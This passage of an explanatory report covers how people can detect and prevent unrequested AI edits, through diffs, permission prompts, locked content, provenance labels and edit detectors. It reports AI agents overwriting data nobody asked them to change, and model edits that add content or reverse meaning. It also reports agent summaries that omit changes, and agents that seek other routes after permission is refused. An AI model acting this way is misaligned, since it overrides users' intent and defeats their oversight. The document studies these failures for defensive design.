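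A program that compares two files works only from their contents. If three prices differ, the comparison finds three differences, whatever the agent was trying to do. Anyone can rerun the comparison and get the same result.

An agent's summary is generated text, so it can be wrong in the same ways as the edit, and for the same reason. If the model mistook the shop's low prices for typos and overwrote them, its summary might describe the change as "cleaned up the price column" or leave it out as a minor repair. Asking the agent to check its summary may help, but the same model does the checking and may repeat the mistake.

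A separate automatic check can do better. Yang and colleagues built an AI-based detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's actions. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its warnings were correct. The same AI model caught 60% when simply asked to find such claims. But the detector checks what the report claims, so it isn't designed to find a changed price that the report never mentions.

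A display can look more objective than it is. In PISTA, the model that writes the code for each step also generates the explanation and the information about formulas and ranges. The user can inspect the real formulas in the spreadsheet, but the panel is partly the agent's own account. A safer design would have a program find and group all the changed cells, and let the model only suggest a label for each group. A bad label could still mislead the user, but the three prices would remain on the list.

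File comparisons don't show why the agent made a change or whether a repair works. They also miss anything outside the files, such as an email the agent sent. The comparison program needs an untouched copy of the old version, and it can miss real changes if its developer chose to have it ignore things such as formatting or hidden sheets.

### Choosing a display

The displays differ in how much they ask of the reader and in what can go missing:

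| Display | What it reveals | What it can hide | Reading required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell or line diff | Every difference between the files | Important changes among thousands of routine ones | 5,003 entries for the shop's sheet |
| Semantic diff with exceptions | The rule, its range and changes that don't fit | Rows where the rule gives a wrong result | Four entries for the same sheet |
| PISTA's steps | Each main decision, while the user can still change it | Effects missing from the model's description | A pause at every step |
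| Rasoi's map | Parts and connections added, modified or removed | Small edits inside a part, and errors in the map | One overview, then closer views as needed |
| NaturalEdit's summary diff | Changes in what the code does | Details that the summary simplifies | A few sentences, or more at higher detail |
| Agent's own summary | The agent's stated purpose and results | Omitted changes and false claims | Usually a few sentences |

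Changes can be shown at several levels of detail. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, 2026) describes a three-level review, designed with developers, that starts with an overview, moves to individual files and ends with pieces of code. The design also marks risky files and lines to show people where to look more closely. Of the developers who responded, 63% expected it to reduce their effort, though this is a prediction rather than a measured result.

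The shop owner could do something similar in a couple of minutes. The four-line semantic diff would show that the agent had changed the price column, which nobody had asked it to do. After restoring the three prices, the owner could test the formula on an ordinary order, a refund and a row with a missing quantity. The agent's summary might then help explain why it changed the prices.

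## Should a tool ask first, limit itself or make its changes easy to undo?

The shop owner could find the three altered prices by reading a four-line list, but a busy owner might not read even that. Software can still offer some protection to people who never look at a change display by asking before it changes anything, restricting what a command can change, or keeping the old version so that they can go back to it.

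### When is a question worth the interruption?

A tool can ask first in several ways. A preview shows the result and waits for the user to accept it, though it still relies on the user to look closely. An approval step describes an action, such as deleting a file, and waits for permission. A program can also have separate commands for correcting and generating, such as "Correct spelling" and "Rewrite", so that the user decides which kind of change to allow by choosing a command. This works only if "Correct spelling" can't do more than its name suggests, and telling the model to correct only spelling doesn't guarantee that. For example, GPT-5 mini added a recommendation to a student's essay when it was instructed to revise the grammar.

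Questions also take time and attention. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a way to decide when a program should act by itself. Its example was LookOut, an assistant that read a person's email, estimated whether they wanted to schedule a meeting, and could then do nothing, ask, or go ahead. According to Knowt's study notes on the paper, the calculation multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results.

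Suppose an editing tool could add citations to a brief, and *p* is the probability that the user wants them. A developer might score the outcomes like this:

| | User wants new citations | User doesn't want them |
|---|---|---|
| Tool adds them | 100 | 0 |
| Tool asks first | 85 | 85 |
| Tool leaves them out | 50 | 100 |

The expected score is 100*p* for adding the citations, 85 for asking, and 50*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 50*p* for leaving them out. Leaving them out is best when *p* is below 30%, adding them is best above 85%, and asking is best in between.

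In these scores, an unwanted citation counts as a nuisance. If it could lead to a fine, −900 might be a fairer score than 0. The tool should then add citations without asking only if the estimated chance that the user wants them is above 98.5%.

The result depends on numbers that are hard to estimate. A developer who wants people to use a feature may score an unwanted action too generously, and a request like "improve this" gives the program little evidence about what the user wants. Horvitz's 12 principles also include choosing a good moment to step in, making a service easy to start and stop, and doing less when the goal is uncertain. LookOut shows that developers can build software on these principles, but one example isn't enough to establish that they prevent mistakes.

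*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi et al., 2019) condenses two decades of such advice into 18 guidelines. A system should make clear what it can do. If it is unsure what the user wants, it should ask or do less. Users should be able to dismiss it easily, correct or reverse its mistakes, and control its general behaviour. The guidelines therefore support all three approaches but do not rank them.

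The researchers began with 168 possible guidelines, grouped them into 35 concepts and cut those to 20 drafts, according to a course summary by Jude (2020). In a later round, 49 design practitioners tested the guidelines against 20 popular products. This test is good evidence that the guidelines are relevant to real software, but it didn't measure whether users make fewer mistakes with products that follow them. Horvitz also co-wrote the guidelines, so their agreement with his principles isn't independent support.

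### Why people stop reading the questions

People respond less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed different versions of a consent dialog to about 80,000 people who cared enough about privacy to have installed an online privacy tool. People agreed more often when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that licence agreements had probably taught even these users to accept such dialogs blindly.

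AI agents create the same problem on a larger scale. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that their attention to prompts had faded with use. They approved the ones they recognised almost automatically, and some didn't review an action at all if they were in a hurry. A developer who looks only at the number of approvals could mistake this for growing trust. These are self-reports, so they don't show how many bad actions the practitioners missed.

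*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. The user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions ran with automatic approval. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode", which allows every action without a prompt, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

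In 31 reports, the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, which gave users too little information to decide whether to approve it. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what they were approving.

Developers have tried to make their tools ask fewer questions. The coding agent Claude Code has an "Auto Mode", partly to reduce this fatigue. Two other coding agents, Copilot CLI and Codex, let users approve an action once or for a whole session. PISTA, the spreadsheet agent, pauses only at its main steps. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares asking users to approve every action with two alternatives. The assistant can handle actions that seem to fit the request and ask about the rest, or it can follow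 standing rules that the user sets beforehand.

Standing rules are convenient, but permission to use a file doesn't imply approval of every change to it. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to. The shop owner would probably have allowed the agent to edit the spreadsheet, and that permission would have covered both the new totals and the overwritten prices. A more useful question would name the consequence, such as "Change three existing prices?" *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) extends this idea to several actions, with an approval screen designed around their combined consequences. For example, an agent might have permission to read customer records and send email, but the owner wouldn't want it to email the records to a stranger.

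### Making people think before they accept

If people approve too quickly, a tool can make quick approval harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who had to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by choosing an ingredient to replace. An AI system suggested answers, some of them wrong. They tried three cognitive forcing functions, design features that push people to think for themselves. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

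People who used these designs accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who only got an explanation with each suggestion. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so these designs may be least helpful to the people most inclined to accept any suggestion.

Before showing the AI version of a brief, an editing tool could apply the same idea by asking a lawyer to enter the number of authorities the finished brief should contain. A lawyer who had entered five would then have a reason to question a sixth. But the experiment involved one small decision at a time, and a person editing a long document might get used to a forced pause, as people do with dialogs. It is therefore uncertain whether the pause would help users catch unrequested changes, though it would probably annoy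 them.

### Limits that software can enforce

Limiting what a tool can change can work even when the user isn't checking the changes. The tool can accept only local replacements, as InkSync does when it asks the model for a list of edits to exact words in the draft. A correction command could be stricter and reject any replacement longer than three words. That limit would probably have kept the two false citations out of David Bernstein's brief, since each was a whole new reference, but it would not stop a model from changing "may" to "will".

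Another option is to lock certain passages. For citations, a program could do this as follows:

1. It replaces each citation with a code, such as CITE-1, and stores the original.
2. The model edits the text around the codes.
3. The program checks that every code appears exactly once in the result, and rejects the result if one is missing or repeated.
4. It puts the original citations back.

The model never receives the citations, so it can't change a digit in one. It could still write a new citation, so the program also needs to check for additions.

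A spreadsheet program can lock cells in a similar way. If the shop owner had locked the price column, the agent could have calculated all 5,000 totals without being able to overwrite a price. But the agent must not be able to remove the lock. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to do a task after a user refuses permission, so an agent that can unlock the column might do so.

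Pictures are harder to protect than citations because preserving a face in a new style means deciding how much change is acceptable, while a citation can be checked for an exact match. Restoring the original pixels outside a marked area doesn't help when the whole picture is supposed to change. Microsoft's support page for Restyle Image, which redraws a photo in a new style, describes a second AI model that looks for prominent faces in the foreground so that the software can preserve people's features. A small face in a crowd may not count as prominent.

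### Five citations in, seven out

A program can also let the model rewrite freely and then compare the facts before and after. Suppose a lawyer gives an editing tool a brief with five citations, here called A to E, and the new version has seven. The check goes like this:

1. Before the edit, the program finds every citation by its form, such as a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, and a page number. It gets A, B, C, D and E.
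2. It does the same after the edit and gets A, B, C, D, E, F and G.
3. It lists everything in the second set that isn't in the first: F and G.
4. It lists everything in the first set that isn't in the second. Here there is nothing.
5. It keeps the old version in place until the lawyer has dealt with F and G.

The program doesn't have to determine whether F and G are real, because the lawyer didn't ask for either. The check therefore needs no legal database or second AI model, which makes it much easier to build than a detector of false citations.

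The program has to compare the citations themselves, not just count them. If the edit had replaced D with F, there would still be five citations, but the program would list F as added and D as missing.

The same method works for numbers, dates and quotations. In *Noland*, where most of the cited cases were real, checking only the case names could have missed the false quotations. Comparing the text inside quotation marks would have flagged any quotation that an edit added.

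The check can miss a good deal:

| Change | What the program finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Courts have sometimes allowed this" becomes "Courts have consistently allowed this", with the same five citations | No change | A much stronger claim |
| Citation C moves to a different sentence | No change | C may not support its new sentence |
| "Sales rose from 40 to 60" becomes "Sales rose from 60 to 40" | No change | The figures have swapped places |
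| A new case appears by name only, without numbers | Possibly no change | An added authority in an unusual form |

It also won't find a citation that was already false in the lawyer's draft. Comparing the order of the facts and the sentence each belongs to would catch some of these changes, but would produce more false alarms when the user wanted the text reorganised.

False alarms matter because people get used to them. If the edit changes "5,000,000" to "5 million", a crude program will report one missing number and one new one. Converting numbers, dates and abbreviations to a standard form before the comparison avoids many of these false alarms, so users are more likely to read the warnings that remain.

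### What a narrow edit costs

A tight limit can make the writing worse. For example, correcting only the errors in "The informations gave to us a big help" gives "The information gave us a big help," which is still awkward. A freer edit could give "The information helped us a lot." In *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues (2016) criticised their field for relying on corrections of specific, labelled errors. They found that the resulting sentences did not always sound acceptable to native speakers, and proposed rewriting whole sentences instead.

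Users may also like a limited tool less. When Röttger and colleagues used reranking to make AI paragraphs more faithful to writers' opinions, writers chose those paragraphs less often.

The drawbacks of a limit depend on what it covers. A cap on the length of each replacement rules out many good edits, because improving a clumsy sentence often means rearranging it. Locking citations is less restrictive, though the model may write a poorer sentence around CITE-1 without information about what it stands for. Comparing the facts afterwards doesn't restrict the model's wording, and its main drawback is the time the user spends dealing with warnings. The comparison therefore seems a better choice than a cap on length for a command called "Improve writing", but a tight cap is reasonable for "Correct spelling" because the user hasn't asked for better style.

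### Undo works only for changes people discover

Most editors let users reverse an action in at least one of three ways. Undo steps back through recent actions, usually in order, so reversing an early AI edit also removes the work that followed it. In many programs, the undo list disappears when the file closes. Version history keeps dated copies for longer and lets the user compare them. Some photo apps keep the original picture next to the edited one, which is especially useful because asking the AI to reverse an edit rarely recovers the original photo.

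It is safer for a tool to act without asking when its changes are easy to undo. In the example based on Horvitz's method, an unwanted citation scored −900 because it could lead to a fine. If the lawyer always noticed the citation and removed it with one click, the score might be 70. The tool could then add citations whenever it was more than 50% sure that the lawyer wanted them.

But if the lawyer noticed only half of the unwanted citations, the average score would be (70 − 900) / 2 = −415. The tool would then have to be about 97% sure, which is close to the 98.5% it needed without undo. Keeping old versions therefore does little to justify silent edits in a document whose errors are hard to see. It is still worth doing, because the old version shows the original text once somebody finds an error.

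Undoing a change also can't recall a copy that has left the user's computer. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts could show whether the user can recover from an action. A tool could then ask only before steps that can't be undone, such as sending an email, and let people correct a draft later.

### AI changes and offers nobody requested

In 2026 the dating app Tinder upset users when its Photo Enhance feature automatically edited some people's existing profile photos, even though the feature had limits and its edits could be undone. Tinder's help page *Photo Enhance* explains that users get a notification, can compare the two versions with a slider, and can return to the original at any time. According to the same page, the tool isn't designed to change facial features or skin tone, and an automatic check confirms that the person still looks like themselves.

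Users reported added teeth, lighter skin and missing freckles, according to *When AI Tries to Improve Us*. If those reports are right, the check did not enforce the limit that Tinder described. Jeni Rubin opened the app after a month away, got the notification and saw a mouth she didn't recognise. "Those are not my teeth," she said in an interview quoted in Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues*. In Star Observer's *Tinder Is Using AI to Quietly ‘Fix’ Your Photos*, a writer described finding a waxy version of himself on his own profile. He turned it off immediately with a button under the photo, so the undo worked, but other people could already have seen the picture. Foley's article for Creative Bloq also points out that Tinder offered the undo only after the edited photos were live.

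Tinder replied that the feature was meant to make photos clearer and had affected only a small number of users. It said more than 90% of people who received an enhanced photo in internal testing had kept it, and fewer than 0.5% had flagged it as inaccurate. Still, it paused the feature in 13 US states while it reviewed the edits.

Those percentages are less reassuring than they sound because someone who never opens the app keeps the new photo by default. If 91% of people never looked and everyone else rejected the edit, Tinder would still find that more than 90% had kept it. The help page mentions giving feedback only for people who turn the edit off, so the number of complaints may also depend on how many people noticed the edit. A fairer measure would be the share of people who kept the new photo after comparing it with the old one.

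Reddit's advertising tool generates AI images but adds them to an advert only if the advertiser chooses to, Foley reports. An independent game developer who uploaded screenshots for an advert found that Reddit had generated fake ones from them, and worried that a careless click on "add all" would be enough to include them. On Amazon, some sellers complained that AI images had appeared in their listings automatically. One asked how to opt out because the pictures didn't show what the products really looked like, which could mislead buyers. Foley's article includes no reply from Reddit or Amazon.

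WhatsApp has annoyed people by asking if they want AI to change their photos. In October 2026, gen-ai.news' *No, I Don't Want to Restyle My Photo With AI* described a pop-up that offers to restyle a photo when the user is about to share it. The photo doesn't change unless the user accepts, so nobody has to find and undo a hidden change. But people who only want to send a picture have to dismiss the offer first, and each needless question makes them more likely to tap through the next one without reading it.

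WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has faced a similar complaint before. In 2025, WhatsApp defended its Meta AI button as "entirely optional", although users could not remove it, according to the BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off*. WhatsApp's answer was about having to use the button, but many of the complaints were about having to see it.

Horvitz's calculation suggests a less intrusive design for both apps. When someone is unlikely to want a feature, the best action is usually to do nothing, and most people sharing a photo probably don't want a new style. WhatsApp could therefore leave "Restyle" in its editing menu for those who look for it. Tinder could put an "Enhance" button under a blurry photo, show the result only to the owner, and leave the original on the profile until the owner chooses to replace it.

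## What do AI labels reveal about the extent of a change?

People who saw an enhanced photo on Tinder usually had no original to compare it with and couldn't undo the enhancement. At best, a viewer in that position gets a provenance label, a mark or data record attached to content to show whether and how someone used AI to make or edit it.

Most labels that people see show only whether AI was involved. A note reading "AI info" beside a portrait could mean that AI removed a speck of dust or replaced the person's teeth. More detailed records exist, but viewers seldom see them.

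### What a content credential can record

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes a technical standard for such records, called Content Credentials. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how they apply to AI. For an edited photo, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The editing program records that it opened an existing photo, and lists that photo as the parent of the new version.
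2. It adds an entry for each action, such as "edited", with the time, the name of the software and a source type.
3. It calculates a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the file, and includes it in the record.
4. It signs the record with a secret key, so that other programs can check who signed it and whether anything has changed since.
5. It stores the record inside the file or separately.

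The source type field is the main sign of AI use. One value means a model made all of the content, and another means a generative model corrected, enhanced or added to existing material. The second value applies whether the edit removed a speck of dust or added a person. The guide's examples also use the values inconsistently. One marks an AI enhancement of an existing file with the value for wholly AI-made content, so a program that checked only this field might classify a retouched photo as wholly generated.

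The current version of the standard (2.4) can also record where a change happened. In one example, AI removes a tree from a photo. The entry gives the position of a rectangle measuring 415 by 390 pixels and includes a note that a tree used to be there. Other examples mark three paragraphs of a PDF and a face that AI replaced between 32.5 and 47 seconds into a video.

The record can also include the user's instruction. Someone could compare it with the list of changed areas to look for unrequested changes. If the instruction was to remove a tree and the list includes a face, the tool probably changed something it shouldn't have. C2PA doesn't describe this use, and it warns that instructions can contain personal information.

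Listing the changed areas is optional, because some tools don't work within clear boundaries. These probably include many tools that redraw a whole photo from a typed instruction, which are the edits for which viewers would most benefit from a list. Even a record with a valid signature can understate the change, for example if the program records only the rectangle that the user selected.

Records are easy to lose as well. A screenshot copies the picture without the credential, and a website can drop the credential when it converts an uploaded file. Text copied from a chat window into a document has no place to store one. Storing the record separately helps only if people can still connect it to the copy they have.

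### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Even when the record survives, a platform decides how much of it to show. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began labelling more AI content in May 2024. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), this followed a recommendation from its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Meta added a "Made with AI" label when it found standard AI markers in a file or when the person posting disclosed AI use.

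Photographers soon complained that basic retouching could trigger Meta's "Made with AI" label on their pictures, as Maginative's *Meta Changes AI Labels to Clear Up User Confusion* reported. The label suggested to viewers that the scene had never existed, when the photographer might only have retouched a photo of a real one. On 1 July 2024, PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* reported that Meta was changing the wording to "AI info".

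In a Partnership on AI case study, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta explained why it replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info". It had found that the old label appeared on content with minor AI edits, which surprised many creators, and it wanted wording that covered content either made or edited with AI. Maginative noted that the detection method stayed the same. The new label avoids misleadingly describing a retouched photo as "Made with AI", but it is more accurate only because it is vaguer. It applies to both retouched and generated photos and doesn't tell viewers which they are looking at.

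Meta now treats AI-created and AI-modified content differently. If the markers in a file show that AI created the content, the post displays "AI info". If they show that AI modified it, the post has no visible label, and viewers have to open the options menu to find out. Meta says that editing tools that use AI to change a picture's size or colour may leave such a marker. The change in labelling deals with the photographers' complaint, but a photo with an altered face can fall into the same category as one with altered colours. Meta requires people to label realistic video and audio that they made or altered digitally, but not images. In adverts, it labels images that its own generative tools created or "significantly edited", for example by generating a new background.

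Few people open the details behind an AI label. Over 29 days in October 2024, Meta counted more than a trillion views of its "AI info" label on Instagram and just over 60 million actions, such as clicking to learn more. That is about six actions per 100,000 views, and the rate on Facebook was about seven. Meta counted a view whenever the label appeared, so one person could account for thousands of views. A label can also inform people who never click it. Even so, details behind a menu are unlikely to reach many viewers.

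Many posts don't get the right label. In March 2026, the Oversight Board expressed concern in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* at reports that Meta applied the C2PA standard inconsistently, even to content from its own AI tools. Instagram has also tested an optional label for whole accounts, according to Roya News' *Instagram tests new feature to boost transparency around AI-generated content*. The label identifies accounts that post content created or modified with AI, so viewers learn even less from it about any one picture.

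### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act also separates minor edits from major ones. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative tools to mark the output so that software can detect it, but it exempts tools when they perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or don't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples on each side of the line:

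| No marking needed | Marking needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar and lightly polishing style, with the meaning unchanged | Summarising, or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Minor colour adjustments | Extreme colour changes that alter the message |
| Blurring a face | Replacing a face or substantially changing it |
| Filling in pixels to fit a new picture shape | Adding or removing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
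| Transcribing a conversation | Generating realistic speech in a particular person's voice |

A tool that makes both kinds of edit only has to mark the substantial ones. The guidelines also exempt source code, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, so this duty does little to help people who use AI in a code editor.

Judging an edit by its effect is sensible because people care more about a changed meaning than about what kind of program changed it. But some of the exemptions assume that the tool works as intended. Transcription is exempt, yet Whisper has produced sentences that nobody said. Even filling in the edge of a picture can change what it shows, as when Apple's reframing tool added a man to a photo of a horse.

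These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the EU adopted in July, gave companies until 2 December to start marking the output of generative tools already on the market. That extension has ended, so the marking duty now covers both old and new tools. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

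The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Under the final version, content generally needs both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, a hidden pattern that a detection program can find. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither.

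Article 50 separately requires organisations and professionals to disclose deep fakes, which are realistic but misleading AI images, audio or video. The same duty applies to AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. The code also offers three visible icons for these disclosures: "AI generated" for content made entirely by AI, "AI modified" for partly changed content, and a basic "AI" icon.

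"Modified" can describe changes as different as swapping a politician's face into a real photograph and adding furniture to a photo of an empty apartment, two examples given by the law firm Philip Lee. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to also record the type of edit, such as removing an object, and tell viewers what changed, such as a face. Neither step is compulsory, so a company can comply with the code without telling anyone what its tool changed. The European Commission also confirms that providers don't have to keep a full history of a file.

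### A grammar command that reverses an argument

The student essay in which Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed a claim about self-driving cars makes a good test of the exemption. Under the guidelines, the reasoning might go as follows:

1. Correcting grammar is standard editing, so the command looks exempt.
2. The guidelines exempt a correction only if it leaves the meaning alone, and this one reversed it.
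3. The edit changed only a few words of that claim, but the test for a substantial alteration also considers meaning, style and intent.
4. The exemption therefore probably doesn't apply, and the tool's provider should have marked the result.

This is only one reading, since the guidelines aren't binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

The provider would also have trouble applying the rule, because it can't tell from the command whether the meaning will change. It would have to check every result, and the AI judges that Kaliutau tested often missed small changes of meaning when the surrounding text had also changed. Marking every grammar edit would be simpler, but a corrected comma would then carry the same mark as a reversed conclusion.

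The mark wouldn't help the student either. It is meant for software to detect, and the code lets providers limit access to their plain-text detectors to verified experts because the results can be unreliable. A detector would also confirm only that AI had edited the essay, which the student already knew. The duty to label published text doesn't normally cover coursework, and a newspaper that published the essay wouldn't have to label it if it had properly reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility.

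Article 50 is mainly meant to protect audiences from deception about where content came from. Writers need a change display to see what a command did to a draft.

### What people infer from a label

Audiences may also read more into a label than it states. Researchers distinguish process labels, which describe how content was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises a comparison by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. A process label alone had little effect on people's intention to engage with a post, and labels that included a warning were better suited to discouraging sharing.

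A label that warns of harm would be unfair on a holiday photo with a brightened sky. To apply one, a platform has to judge whether the content is misleading, while a label that describes how content was made needs only a reliable record of that process.

The wording of a label can affect what people think it means. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes earlier research in which people correctly connected "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but took "Manipulated" or "Deepfake" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. It also describes a study in which Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs. Every design led people to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others.

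*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on text with a nationally representative sample of British adults. People rated a text as less accurate when its label attributed it to AI, but the label had little effect on the other outcomes. The drop in accuracy ratings was smaller when the researchers had first drawn people's attention to the use of AI in writing.

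In the other experiment, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. A label may therefore make people doubt a text's accuracy without making it less persuasive, although the two experiments used different texts and samples.

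*Unspectacular Feed* also summarises research by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people were sceptical of headlines with an AI label and linked this to an assumption that AI had done all the work. The photographers had feared that "Made with AI" would give much the same impression. A more specific label, such as "AI corrected the spelling", might prevent this, but these experiments measured belief, trust and persuasion, not whether any wording helps people tell a light edit from a heavy one.

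Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled content. *Unspectacular Feed* describes another experiment in which labels on AI images made people more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims that came with labelled AI images. Labels on other pictures could therefore make an altered photo that has lost its credential more believable.

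### Estimating the edits from the finished text

When no record survives, a program can try to work out what AI changed. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, describe a program that estimates which words AI edited from the finished text alone. They trained and used it as follows:

1. They took texts by human writers and AI-edited versions of them, and matched the words in each pair.
2. They labelled each word in the edited version as kept, replaced or inserted. A replaced word also got an intensity between 0 and 1, which was higher if the new word was less similar to the old one in context. Inserted words got 1.
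3. They trained a language model to predict these labels from the edited version alone.
4. Given a new text, the program estimates how likely it is that AI edited each word, and how large the edit was.

The program can also give a whole text a single score, which is the share of words edited times their average intensity. A text would score 0.08 if AI changed 40% of the words lightly, with an intensity of 0.2 (0.4 × 0.2), or 10% of them heavily, with an intensity of 0.8 (0.1 × 0.8). The estimates for each word show which happened.

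In tests, MixDetect scored a randomly chosen edited word higher than a randomly chosen unedited one 88.5% of the time. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks edited words ahead of unedited ones, was 0.835 out of 1 when calculated for the words of all the texts together, but 0.679 when calculated for each text and then averaged. The first figure is probably higher partly because MixDetect can tell heavily edited texts from untouched ones, which doesn't help someone looking for the changed words in a single document.

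Its estimates of how much each replaced word had changed were rougher, correlating at only 0.384 with the reference values. But it was good at telling AI editing from human editing. In a test on 86 sets of texts, the average score was about 0.01 for both the original drafts and the human revisions, and 0.594 for the AI-edited versions.

MixDetect is weakest on the small edits that can reverse a meaning. A Grammarly command called "Fix any mistakes" barely changed its scores. That is reasonable for a light correction, but a small edit that changes a conclusion could also go unnoticed. MixDetect labels only the finished text, so it can't show that a word such as "perhaps" was deleted. Bao and colleagues warn against using MixDetect as the only basis for serious decisions, such as accusing someone of academic misconduct.

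An editing program doesn't need to guess, because it can log each change as it happens. InkSync, for example, keeps track of the AI text it inserts so that someone can audit it later. A log that stores both the old and the new wording is far more informative than an estimate:

| What someone wants to know | MixDetect | Log kept while editing |
|---|---|---|
| Which words did AI add or replace? | An estimate for each word | The exact words |
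| What did the text say before? | Not available | The original wording |
| What did AI delete? | Not available | The exact deletions |
| What if the writer pasted in AI text from another program? | It may recognise the text as AI-edited | The log may show only that the writer pasted something |
| What if only the finished text is available? | It still works | The log is no use |

A log may contain private drafts, so writers have good reason not to send it with the finished text. The logging option in the European code covers only a tool's output and is meant for checking whether a text came from that tool, so it wouldn't make up for a missing log.

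A detector is therefore more useful to a teacher or editor who receives only the finished work, and a log is more useful to the writer. In David Bernstein's brief, a detector might have highlighted most of each reworded passage, including the wording he wanted, while a log could have singled out the two false citations.
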